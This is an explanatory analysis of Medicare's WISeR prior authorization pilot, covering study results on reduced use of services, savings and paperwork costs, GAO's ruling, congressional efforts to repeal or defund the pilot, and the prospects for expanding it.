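*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes from the study, in which injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Suppose a typical state in each group recorded 1,000 injections a month before 2026. The pilot state would then fall to 930, and the other state would rise to 1,140. If the pilot state had followed the trend elsewhere, it would also have reached 1,140, so it would have 210 fewer injections than expected, or 18% less.

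| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Gap by this simple method | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | 7% fall | 14% rise | 18% | 15% |
| Other targeted services | 22% fall | 4% fall | 19% | Nearly 20% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | 2% fall | 5% rise | 7% | No significant change |

The published results differ slightly from the simple ones, probably because the researchers' statistical model adjusts for differences that raw averages leave out.

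In the example, only 70 of the 210 missing injections come from an actual decline. The other 140 come from growth that happened elsewhere but not in the pilot states. The estimate for injections therefore depends heavily on assuming that, without the pilot, their number would have grown as fast in Ohio or Texas as it did elsewhere.

The last row of the table helps test that assumption. It presumably covers deep brain stimulation and image-guided lumbar decompression, the two services that CMS postponed. Doctors did not need approval for them, so a large drop would have suggested a cause other than the pilot. The researchers found no significant drop, which supports their conclusion.

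If the 7% gap reflected a wider trend in the six states, removing that trend would reduce the simple estimates for injections and for the other services to about 13% each. But the gap could easily be chance, since doctors perform these two procedures much less often than spinal injections.

### Possible problems with the data

Accounts of the study differ on whose records it used. Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about employers' health insurance, says the counts are not limited to people in Medicare. The University of Minnesota, where Neprash works, says they cover Original Medicare patients, and its account is more likely to be right. If Levin-Scherz were right, the pilot's effect would be larger than it looks, because people with other insurance did not need the new approvals. For example, if Original Medicare patients received half of the injections in the database, a 15% overall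 drop would mean a 30% drop among them.

The database also leaves out doctors who do not use Epic's software. Epic sells mainly to hospitals and large medical groups, so independent pain clinics and surgery centers are probably underrepresented. Use of the services may have fallen further in those places, which have fewer staff to handle requests. If more hospitals joined the database in some states than in others, the counts could change without any change in care. Comparison with the postponed services partly guards against this error, because new hospitals would have raised the counts for those services too.

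A cut in Medicare's payment for skin substitutes, which took effect on the same day as the pilot, could also bias the study. The cut applied nationwide, so the comparison removes its effect if doctors everywhere responded alike. But use of these products varied widely before the cut. KFF found that Medicare spent $143 per person on them in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma, compared with $310 nationwide. If the cut reduced use more in the pilot states, the study would wrongly attribute some of that decline to prior authorization. This could affect the result for the other services but not the one for injections.

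Some patients may have gone to another state for care, as Bill Curry, the Oklahoma cattle farmer, was considering. If 5% of patients did so, injections in the pilot states would fall by 5% even though nobody had lost treatment. That many are unlikely to travel, since most people in Texas or Ohio live far from another state. A doctor could more easily switch to a treatment that is not on the pilot's list, and a study of the listed services would not detect the substitute.

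None of these problems seems large enough to explain the whole decline. The decline began when the pilot did, and it appeared both in injections, which the skin substitute cut did not affect, and in the other services. Its exact size is less certain.

### Why did use fall?

Late decisions could account for most of the drop in the first quarter. If every injection took place about 19 days late, 21% of those due from January to March would fall in April or later. The University of Washington's medical system reported waits of 15 to 20 days that spring.

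But a delay of constant length reduces use only when it begins. In the second quarter, patients held over from March would have offset those held over to July, and use would have returned to normal. If waits had become shorter, use would have risen above normal while clinics cleared their backlogs. Injections were still 9% below the expected level that quarter, so delay alone can explain the whole decline only if waits kept growing through June.

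Some doctors may also have treated patients in December 2025 to avoid the new process, which would have reduced demand in early 2026. That effect should also fade quickly.

Refusals could explain much of what remains, since the known refusal rates in Texas and Ohio are at least as high as the second-quarter gap for injections. But many patients get approval after a first refusal. Separate results for Ohio in January would help test this, because the review company there planned to approve every request until its software was ready. If use fell while it was approving everything, refusals could not have been the cause.

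Doctors may also have stopped requesting approval, either because they know a patient does not meet Medicare's rules or because they think the patient qualifies but find the paperwork too much trouble for an injection. Other patients give up after a refusal, or get an approval and never come back for the procedure.

Later data could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What later data should show |
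|---|---|
| Delay from the troubled launch | Use returns to normal, after a temporary rise as clinics clear their backlogs |
| Refusals | Use stays low, mostly among patients with a final refusal, and falls furthest where the company refuses most |
| Requests never made | Doctors send in far fewer requests than the number of procedures they used to perform |
| Patients giving up | Many refusals with no resubmission, and many approvals that expire after 120 days without a claim |
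| Care moved elsewhere | Use rises in neighboring states or in similar treatments outside the pilot |

By June, injections were partly following the first pattern, while the other services had barely recovered. Many of these other services are implants that cost thousands of dollars, so few providers would risk treating patients before getting approval, and the company earns far more from refusing an implant than an injection. Implants also take longer to arrange, so a delay in January might still have been holding up operations in May. Results for July to December should show whether the high price or the longer preparation matters more.

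Even complete data of this kind would not show whether patients needed the care they lost. Suppose two doctors each stop requesting injections for ten patients, one because the patients did not meet Medicare's rules and the other because the office could not spare the staff to prove that they did. The records would show ten fewer requests and ten fewer injections for each doctor.

Neprash said the key question the study cannot yet answer is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To answer it, someone would have to read the untreated patients' records and find out how they fared.

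### Waste removed or access lost?

Levin-Scherz sees the decline mainly as a success. He considers all the services low-value, though he accepts that some patients might benefit, and argues that reviewing elective procedures with no clear evidence of benefit can save money and spare patients side effects. CMS also says that inappropriate treatment can harm patients through cost, anxiety, and complications such as infection. This argument is reasonable for epidural injections, whose average benefit in trials was small and brief, but weaker for bladder or breathing stimulators.

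KFF's counts do not support his further claim that the six states had chronically high rates of these procedures, which would make waste a more likely explanation. In 2024, about 32 of every 1,000 people in Original Medicare in the six states received a listed service, compared with about 33 nationwide.

The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that refusals mostly prevent unnecessary care. It points out that doctors and patients appealed fewer than 12% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023, and that most successful appeals supplied missing paperwork. But the lack of an appeal is weak evidence that the patient did not need the treatment.

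Critics interpret the same decline as a loss of access to care. AcademyHealth and Yaver argue that the pilot adds barriers and delays critical care instead of reducing waste, and EFF points to doctors' reports of patients in pain and canceled surgeries. Their best argument is that the paperwork makes access to care depend on how well staffed a patient's clinic is rather than on the patient's need.

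The recovery in injections makes it harder to argue that all the care lost in the first quarter was unnecessary. If the patients who returned in the spring met Medicare's rules, the pilot only delayed their care. Otherwise, doctors had learned to write records that pass review, and the pilot was becoming less effective at preventing unnecessary care. The recovery also suggests that many of the patients who lost access in the winter later regained it.

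Barnett said the early results suggest that doctors "may be adapting rapidly" to the system, and he questioned whether what might be a small change in who gets care would justify the extra work. The second-quarter figures for injections support that concern.

### How much could Medicare save?

Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research center, believed the pilot could save Medicare money, but how much is less clear. *CMS Announces “WISeR” Prior Authorization Payment Model for Fee-for-Service Medicare*, a July 2025 notice from ASRA, a medical society for anesthesiologists and pain specialists, put CMS's hoped-for savings at about $3 billion. The notice does not give a source for the figure or state how many years it covers.

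A rough calculation suggests that the pilot will save much less unless CMS expands it. Medicare spent $12.3 billion on the listed services nationwide in 2024, about $10.2 billion of it on skin substitutes. After the 90% cut in the price of those products, the same services would cost about $3.1 billion. The six states have 19.3% of the people in Original Medicare, so their share of that spending would be about $600 million a year.

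If spending fell by the same 15% to 20% as use, Medicare would save $90 million to $120 million a year, or $540 million to $720 million over six years, before paying the review companies. At 2024 prices, a 20% fall would have saved about $2.8 billion over six years, close to the figure that ASRA reported. The match may be a coincidence, but any early estimate depended heavily on the old price of skin substitutes.

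CMS's Office of the Actuary, which estimates the cost of Medicare policies, assessed the pilot's potential impact, and EFF obtained the estimates through its lawsuit. Wolf (2026), in *The Secret Plan to Hand Your Medicare Over to AI*, reports that the actuaries warned of "significant overpayment" to the companies, because fraud and price-gouging had inflated past spending on skin substitutes. CMS has since reduced that risk by basing the companies' pay on current prices. The actuaries also wrote that the companies would have an incentive to deny "as many claims as possible". Wolf, a critic of the pilot, does not report their estimate of the total savings.

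The actuaries assumed that the companies would keep 10% to 20% of the savings and Medicare would keep the rest, but the contracts give the companies 25%. Poor service is unlikely to reduce the companies' pay much at first because, according to Wolf, they get full credit for quality in the first year just for submitting their data.

Medicare's savings also depend on why use fell. Medicare saves the full amount when a doctor stops requesting unnecessary injections, but not when a patient who was refused one procedure has another instead. The study did not measure spending, so it cannot show how often either happened.

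### What does the work cost clinics?

Medicare's accounts do not include the time doctors and hospital staff spend on prior authorization. The Washington State Hospital Association warned that the extra staff and hours its members had reported could raise the cost of care, according to Healthcare Dive. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests Algorithms to Streamline Prior Authorization* reports that doctors spend 13 hours a week on prior authorization paperwork, but that figure predates the pilot and covers insurers in general. No comparable measurement for WISeR appears to be public.

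Even a little paperwork per request could matter for cheap procedures, because clinics have to do it for every patient and only a few treatments are prevented. The table below is based on assumed staff costs of $40 an hour, with half an hour for an injection request and two hours for a stimulator request. It uses the earlier prices of $300 for an injection and $17,200 for a stimulator, and the declines in use from the second quarter. The 18% decline is an average for all services other than injections, so the decline for stimulators alone may differ.

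| For every 100 patients whose doctors plan the treatment | Epidural injection | Implanted stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments that no longer take place | 9 | 18 |
| Medicare spending avoided | $2,700 | $309,600 |
| Company's share, if all of these were refusals | $655 | $75,078 |
| Clinics' staff time | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Amount left | $45 | $226,522 |

On these assumptions, the staff time for injection requests costs almost as much as Medicare saves. If each request took 45 minutes, the total cost would exceed the savings. For stimulators, clinics could spend many hours on each request and the pilot would still save money overall. The staff costs are guesses, but the difference between the two services is so large that better figures would probably not reverse it.

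Medicare gets the savings while the clinics pay for the work, so the pilot can look successful in the federal budget even if it costs more than it saves overall. The table also omits the effects on patients. Avoiding an operation that would have done no good is worth more than the money saved, because the patient also avoids the risks of surgery. If the operation would have relieved years of pain, the harm to the patient may outweigh the savings.

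### The official evaluation

The law behind the Innovation Center requires CMS to evaluate each test and publish the results. The evaluation must cover the quality of care, including how patients fare, and changes in Medicare spending. CMS has hired contractors to do this, and EFF has published their contracts. CMS does not appear to have announced a date for the first report. Asher and colleagues' evaluation of the ambulance program appeared more than six years after that program began.

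The evaluators have data that Neprash and Barnett lacked. Medicare's claims cover every clinic that bills the program, whatever software it uses, and they show when a patient gets treatment in another state or has a different procedure. CMS also knows the outcome of each request, so it could follow people after a refusal to see whether they later needed surgery, went to an emergency department or filled more opioid prescriptions.

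Net savings will matter to CMS as well. GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, reports that the Innovation Center has expanded only four of 70 models nationwide, and all four achieved net savings during testing.

Medicare claims do not record how much pain someone is in or whether they can walk to the store. Doctors who give epidural injections have to measure pain or disability again afterward, but a patient who never gets the injection may have no follow-up score. The evaluators would have to survey patients, including those whose doctors gave up on getting approval or never requested it. The most useful comparison would be between patients the companies narrowly approved and patients with similar records they narrowly refused.

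## Can the pilot be stopped, and can it be extended?

Congress can end the pilot by passing a law, and CMS can end it on its own. By December 7, 2026, neither had done so. In June a House committee voted without opposition to ban spending on the pilot, but the ban has not become law. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. CMS can add services and states to the pilot fairly easily, but a permanent national program would require findings about spending and quality that the agency cannot yet make.

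### What the law lets CMS do

Congress created the Innovation Center in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act lets the center run tests and waive parts of Medicare law for them, so CMS did not need a vote in Congress to start WISeR.

The same section makes the pilot hard for outsiders to stop. It gives the center $10 billion every ten years, so the center does not depend on Congress's annual spending bills. It also bars courts from reviewing CMS's choice of what to test, where, with which companies and for how long. A hospital in Ohio, for example, could not challenge the choice of its state in court. It might argue that CMS had exceeded its legal powers, but that case would be difficult to win.

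Section 1115A also requires CMS to end or change a test once it is under way unless the agency expects it to improve care without raising spending, lower spending without harming care, or do both. CMS's chief actuary must certify the expected effect on spending. The agency can end a test at any time, and in March 2025 it announced it would end four of the center's other tests early. WISeR's first three-year period finishes at the end of 2028, which would be a convenient point to drop the pilot or replace a company.

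### GAO's decision

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires federal agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect. CMS did not send them its July 2025 notice of the pilot. On December 18, two weeks before the launch, Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Patty Murray, Richard Blumenthal and Kirsten Gillibrand asked GAO whether the notice counted as a rule. They wanted a quick answer because the pilot was about to begin, according to a background note from the Senate Finance Committee (2026). GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in the pilot's fifth month.

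GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) concluded that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it. The Act defines a rule broadly, as almost any agency statement about the future that carries out law or policy or sets out the agency's procedures.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, argued that the Act did not apply because the notice was only guidance. GAO had rejected this argument before, including in 2012, when HHS used a memo to invite states to test changes to a welfare program. A document can meet the Act's definition even if an agency calls it guidance. HHS also said it had informally told some members and committees of Congress about the pilot, but the Act requires a formal report.

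The harder question was whether the notice fell under one of the Act's exceptions. Agencies do not have to submit rules about their own procedures that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. HHS argued that its models are voluntary and that WISeR does not change who qualifies for Medicare, what it covers or how much it pays. On this view, a doctor who follows the existing coverage rules should get the same answer as before.

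GAO replied that only the technology companies had volunteered. For doctors and hospitals, taking part is "largely involuntary", because they can choose only between a review before treatment and a review after it. GAO also noted that Medicare contractors still formally pay or deny each claim, but have to follow the review company's finding. It compared this transfer of authority to one in a 1982 case, in which a federal appeals court ruled that HHS had substantially affected the rights of home health agencies by making them send claims to contractors instead of directly to the department.

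The companies also use new technology and earn money when Medicare does not pay for a service. GAO cited the American Medical Association's warning that paying companies for denied services could lead them to refuse necessary care. GAO concluded that the new reviewers, their methods and their pay could change the outcome of some claims even though the written criteria stayed the same.

GAO wrote that the pilot's effects were still unclear, and it did not find that the pilot had led to wrong refusals. It said it had to consider possible effects because the Act requires agencies to submit a rule before anyone can know its actual effects. This reasoning answers HHS's main argument well, because even though the coverage criteria have not changed, a different reviewer with a different financial interest may judge a borderline request differently.

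### What the decision changed

The pilot continued. GAO advises Congress and cannot order an agency to stop anything. The Congressional Review Act also bars courts from reviewing what agencies do or fail to do under it, and most judges have read this as ruling out lawsuits over an agency's failure to submit a rule.

GAO's opinion did give Congress a faster way to repeal the pilot. When an agency fails to submit a rule, Congress treats the printing of GAO's opinion in the Congressional Record as the rule's submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*. Wyden had the opinion printed there, which started a 60-day period for using the Act's special procedures. The Senate counts only days when it is in session, so a vote in July was still in time.

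Under those procedures, the Senate can pass a resolution overturning a rule by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The House has no equivalent shortcut, and the president can veto the resolution, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the resolution became law, the notice would lose its force, and CMS could not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passed a law allowing it. Repeal could therefore have prevented CMS from testing even an improved version of the pilot.

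Democrats introduced repeal resolutions in both chambers on May 20, according to MedCity News (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS’ WISeR AI prior auth* names Maria Cantwell of Washington among the Senate sponsors. Suzan DelBene of Washington and Greg Landsman of Ohio introduced the House version. All three represent states in the pilot.

### The funding ban in the House

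Opponents were also trying to cut off the pilot's funding. In a March 27 letter (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026), House members asked the leaders of the subcommittee that writes the health spending bill to prohibit WISeR in the 2027 bill. On June 9, the full Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee added such a ban.

Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot* quotes the main provision, under which "none of the funds made available in this Act or any other Act" could pay for WISeR. The ban would also cover any other model that adds prior authorization to Original Medicare. The words "any other Act" matter because the Innovation Center gets its money from the Affordable Care Act, so a ban limited to that year's health spending might have had little effect.

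Lois Frankel, a Florida Democrat, had worked on the amendment with Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican and anesthesiologist, according to Healthcare Dive. Frankel argued that people had earned their Medicare over a lifetime of work and that AI was taking priority over doctors' judgment and patients' needs. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who chairs the health subcommittee, called the amendment "bipartisan".

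In its own, more cautious explanation, the committee expressed concern about burdens and delays for patients and doctors. It said that any plan for prior authorization in Original Medicare needed "robust congressional oversight" and an open evaluation of its effects on access to care, paperwork and costs. It also asked CMS to explain in its 2028 budget request how it had chosen the six states and what effect the pilot had had. A Republican who thinks Medicare wastes a lot of money could agree with all of this and still object to how CMS had handled the pilot.

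The vote shows that opposition to the pilot extends beyond Democrats, but it is weaker evidence that Republicans support ending it than the word "unanimous" suggests. The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote, so no member had to go on record, according to Becker's *House committee votes to block funding for WISeR prior authorization pilot*. It then approved the whole spending bill 34 to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). Some members who had accepted the ban therefore voted against the bill containing it.

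The committee had backed a similar amendment to the 2026 spending bill, according to Becker's, but Congress left it out of the final law even though Democrats were still pressing for it in January.

### The Senate vote

On July 16 the Senate rejected a motion to take up Wyden's resolution by 50 votes to 46. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) shows that every Republican who voted opposed the motion, while every Democrat who voted and the two independents who sit with them supported it. Three Republicans and one Democrat were absent, too few to have changed the result.

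Of the 12 senators from the pilot states, the six Democrats from Arizona, New Jersey and Washington voted to take up the repeal, and the six Republicans from Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas voted against it. Their constituents' complaints about delays evidently did not persuade the Republicans to break with the administration.

Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Finance Committee, defended the pilot in the debate (Congressional Record, 2026). He argued that Medicare rewards doctors for the amount of care they give instead of its quality. He said that unclear coverage rules leave honest doctors unpaid while dishonest ones exploit the gaps, and that a review would tell doctors in advance whether Medicare would pay. He also warned that ending the pilot early would take away a tool that might reduce waste. Seven months was too short to find out whether the pilot could work once the companies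 had fixed their early problems.

Crapo's main example was less convincing. He said that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $256 million in 2019 to $10 billion in 2024, and that technology could have detected the increase. Wyden had already told the Senate that Medicare had cut the price, and that skin substitutes made up less than 1% of the services under review in Washington State. In fact, the pilot does not cover skin substitutes in Washington at all. Crapo also said that board-certified clinicians make the final decision when a problem arises, but CMS's public rules require only a licensed clinician.

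Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, told the Senate about Joanne, a Medicare patient from Quilcene. A scan had shown a herniated disc pressing on her sciatic nerve. Murray said Joanne waited six weeks for approval of an epidural injection that she could previously have had soon after her doctor recommended it. Murray also objected that the companies are paid a percentage of the cost of the care they deny, which is broadly correct.

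But she went too far in saying that WISeR had brought prior authorization to traditional Medicare for the first time, since Medicare already required it for some ambulance rides and outpatient procedures. She also described AI as denying care, although a clinician must review every denial. The delays and the companies' pay are good reasons for concern even without these claims.

House Republicans accepted a ban in June, and Senate Republicans unanimously rejected repeal five weeks later, but the circumstances differed. The House ban was an amendment that a Republican had helped write, and no member had to vote for it by name. Senate Republicans had to vote on the record on a Democratic resolution against their own president's policy. If the resolution had succeeded, it would also have restricted what CMS could try later.

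### The December spending deadline

The 2027 budget year began on October 1 without a full-year health spending law. On September 1, the House had passed a stopgap bill to fund the government until December 11 (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026), and the bill became law. A stopgap generally continues the previous year's funding under the same conditions, and the 2026 spending law did not ban WISeR, so the pilot continued.

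Congress was trying to agree on what should happen after Monday, December 7. The Senate was preparing a large package to fund the government into early 2027, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). The package could also include the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and health care reforms. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. The main disputes were over other matters, such as military action against Iran, and it was unclear whether the health care reforms would include anything about WISeR.

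The House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans, attacked the Senate's package and demanded a "clean" bill, which would only continue current funding and so leave out the ban on WISeR. Harris, who helped write the ban, has chaired the caucus.

Another stopgap was much more likely than a full-year law. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's spending committee, said he had heard no one discuss finishing the full-year bills and expected an extension into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats wanted a date in February. Lawmakers can attach exceptions to a stopgap, so they could add the ban. If they don't, the pilot will continue on the same terms.

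A government shutdown would probably not stop it either. Medicare pays claims from trust funds that do not need an annual vote, and the Innovation Center has its own money. Some of the staff who oversee the companies might have to stop work, which could weaken oversight while the reviews continued.

### The new Congress

Democrats won control of the House in November, and Hakeem Jeffries is the presumptive speaker from January 3, 2027 (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Bills and resolutions that Congress has not passed by then expire, so supporters would have to reintroduce the May resolutions and a separate repeal bill that House Democrats introduced in late 2025. Healthcare Dive reported in June that the repeal bill had not advanced.

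| Way to stop the pilot | Who has to agree | How long it would last | Position on December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal under the Congressional Review Act | House, Senate (simple majority) and president | Permanently, with a ban on similar rules | The Senate refused to take it up |
| Ordinary repeal law | House, Senate (usually 60 votes) and president | Until Congress changes the law again | A House bill has not advanced |
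| Ban on funding | House, Senate (usually 60 votes) and president | Usually one budget year at a time | A House committee has approved it |
| Decision by CMS | CMS | As long as CMS chooses | CMS is continuing the pilot |

The new Congress might be able to use the Congressional Review Act's faster procedure, depending on how many days each chamber meets in 2026. A new Congress gets a fresh review period for rules submitted in roughly the last 60 working days of the old one, and GAO's opinion dates from May. Either way, repeal would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Donald Trump seems unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's pilot.

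A funding ban has a better chance because it would be part of a much larger law, which the president could block only by rejecting the spending for whole departments. If Congress passes a stopgap spending bill that lasts into February or March, the new House will help write the final 2027 health spending law. It would still have to agree on a text with the Senate, whose spending committee has proposed its own bill. *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (AcademyHealth, 2026) describes that bill's plans for health research, but it is unclear whether the bill restricts WISeR.

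Even a successful ban would need renewing, since such provisions usually last only as long as the spending law that contains them. Congress would also have to settle practical questions, such as how to pay the companies for refusals they had already made. CMS pays them months after each quarter ends, so a sudden ban could leave it unable to pay for that work.

The new House majority can investigate the pilot without help from the Senate or the president. Its committees can hold hearings and demand documents from CMS, including the agency's audit results for each company. Lawmakers asked for similar information in 2026, but they were in the minority and could not compel an answer. If the audits show that few refusals were wrong, they could also help the pilot's defenders.

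### The lawsuit over records

EFF sued in March 2026 to get records about the pilot, not to end it. The suit was filed under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records and lets people sue an agency that fails to provide them. EFF wanted to know how the pilot works, and in particular whether anyone had tested the companies' software for accuracy, bias or invented facts.

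CMS has since handed over records in batches. EFF published the first large batch, about 1,000 pages, on September 8. It included Medicare contractors' reports on late decisions and refusals. Cohen wrote for EFF that those records revealed "operational chaos," delays, and reports of harm to patients. A second batch, released on October 27, contained more than 800 pages. Hanson reported in Newsweek that it included CMS's demands for information and corrective plans, and the companies' replies. EFF has also published the contracts and the companies' applications.

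Much of what the public knows about the pilot's first three months comes from this lawsuit. CMS had warned four of the six companies by the end of March, but doctors and patients in those states could not read the warnings until October.

The released letters date from January to March, and the contractors' reports that EFF has described are from the same months or early April, so they cannot show whether the companies improved over the summer. EFF's list of the released records includes no audit results for individual companies and no tests of the software.

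That does not prove that CMS is withholding such tests. The Freedom of Information Act covers only records an agency already has. If CMS never asked the companies to test their software, or if they tested it and didn't share the results, CMS may have nothing to release. The Act also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, which could cover details of how the software works. If CMS had no tests, that would be more worrying than if it were keeping them secret, because it would mean the agency had been relying on the companies' assurances.

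### Adding services or states

CMS can add services, regions and companies to the pilot under its power to run tests, without first showing that the pilot has saved money or kept care at the same standard.

GAO's decision may complicate expanding the pilot. If the original notice was a rule, a new notice adding states or procedures would probably be one too. CMS would then have to send it to Congress, which would get another chance to use the faster repeal process. Adding many states would also undermine the research, because CMS needs states outside the pilot for comparison.

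The services most likely to be added first are deep brain stimulation and image-guided lumbar decompression. CMS had already published its intention to include them but postponed both, citing the need for "additional time for operational readiness", according to *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown University's health insurance research center (CHIR).

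A planning document from June 2025, the month CMS announced the pilot, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and some medicines as possible additions. CMS left all of these off the pilot's first list and does not appear to have decided since then to add any of them.

Some of the ideas would also fit badly with the pilot as CMS designed it.

| Possible addition | Why it would be difficult |
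|---|---|
| Air ambulances | Many flights are emergencies, which the pilot excludes. Reviews could cover only planned flights, such as some transfers between hospitals. |
| Cancer treatment | CMS avoided it at first because one treatment plan may need several linked requests. Delays could also do more harm than they do with most of the current services. |
| MRI scans | Doctors order them in large numbers, and each costs far less than an implant. The paperwork could use up much of the savings, as it may with spinal injections. |
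| Medicines | Original Medicare mainly covers drugs that patients receive in a clinic or hospital, often repeatedly. CMS avoided repeated treatments when it chose the first services. |

A 2014 law required Medicare to impose prior authorization on doctors whose orders for advanced scans most often departed from medical guidelines. CMS suspended the program in 2024, after years of delays, without ever imposing that requirement. Private insurers commonly require approval for MRI scans, so requiring it in Medicare is plausible, but CMS would have to solve problems that stopped its earlier attempt.

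Critics still have good reason to pay attention to the document, because CMS chose its short first list with later additions in mind. A cancer patient in Texas does not need approval under WISeR today, but the law would allow CMS to require it during the test.

### The test for a national program

Section 1115A sets a stricter standard for expanding the pilot nationwide than for testing it. The government must find that expansion would either lower spending without reducing the quality of care or improve quality without raising spending, and that it would not deny or limit patients' coverage or benefits. CMS's chief actuary must certify that expansion would not increase Medicare's net spending. CMS would then have to propose a rule and consider public comments, which it did not have to do before starting the pilot.

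The spending requirement may be the easiest to meet. Medicare keeps at least 75% of the estimated savings from refusals. If the estimates are accurate, it loses money only when the extra costs, such as treating refused patients in other ways and handling appeals, exceed that share. That could happen with a cheap injection if many patients go to the hospital instead, but it is much less likely with a $17,200 implant.

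The total savings might still be modest. The listed services now cost Medicare roughly $3.1 billion a year nationwide, after the price cut for skin substitutes. If their use fell everywhere by 15% to 20%, as it did in the pilot states in early 2026, Medicare would save about $470 million to $620 million a year before paying the companies. The actuary would also have to account for the recovery in spinal injections that spring and for CMS's decision to start in states with high past spending on these services.

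Quality will be harder to judge, because Medicare's claims data contain little about pain or incontinence, which many of the services treat. If the evaluators find no increase in hospital admissions, CMS could say that quality had not fallen, even if some patients had spent months in avoidable pain.

The requirement about benefits could cause the sharpest dispute. CMS would argue that WISeR does not change coverage because the companies apply existing rules. Opponents could answer that a benefit is of little use to a patient who qualifies for an implant but cannot get it because the clinic has given up on the paperwork. The ambulance program passed the same kind of test and was expanded nationally, but its patients could often reach dialysis another way. For nerve stimulators, CMS would need to show how many refused patients had qualified.
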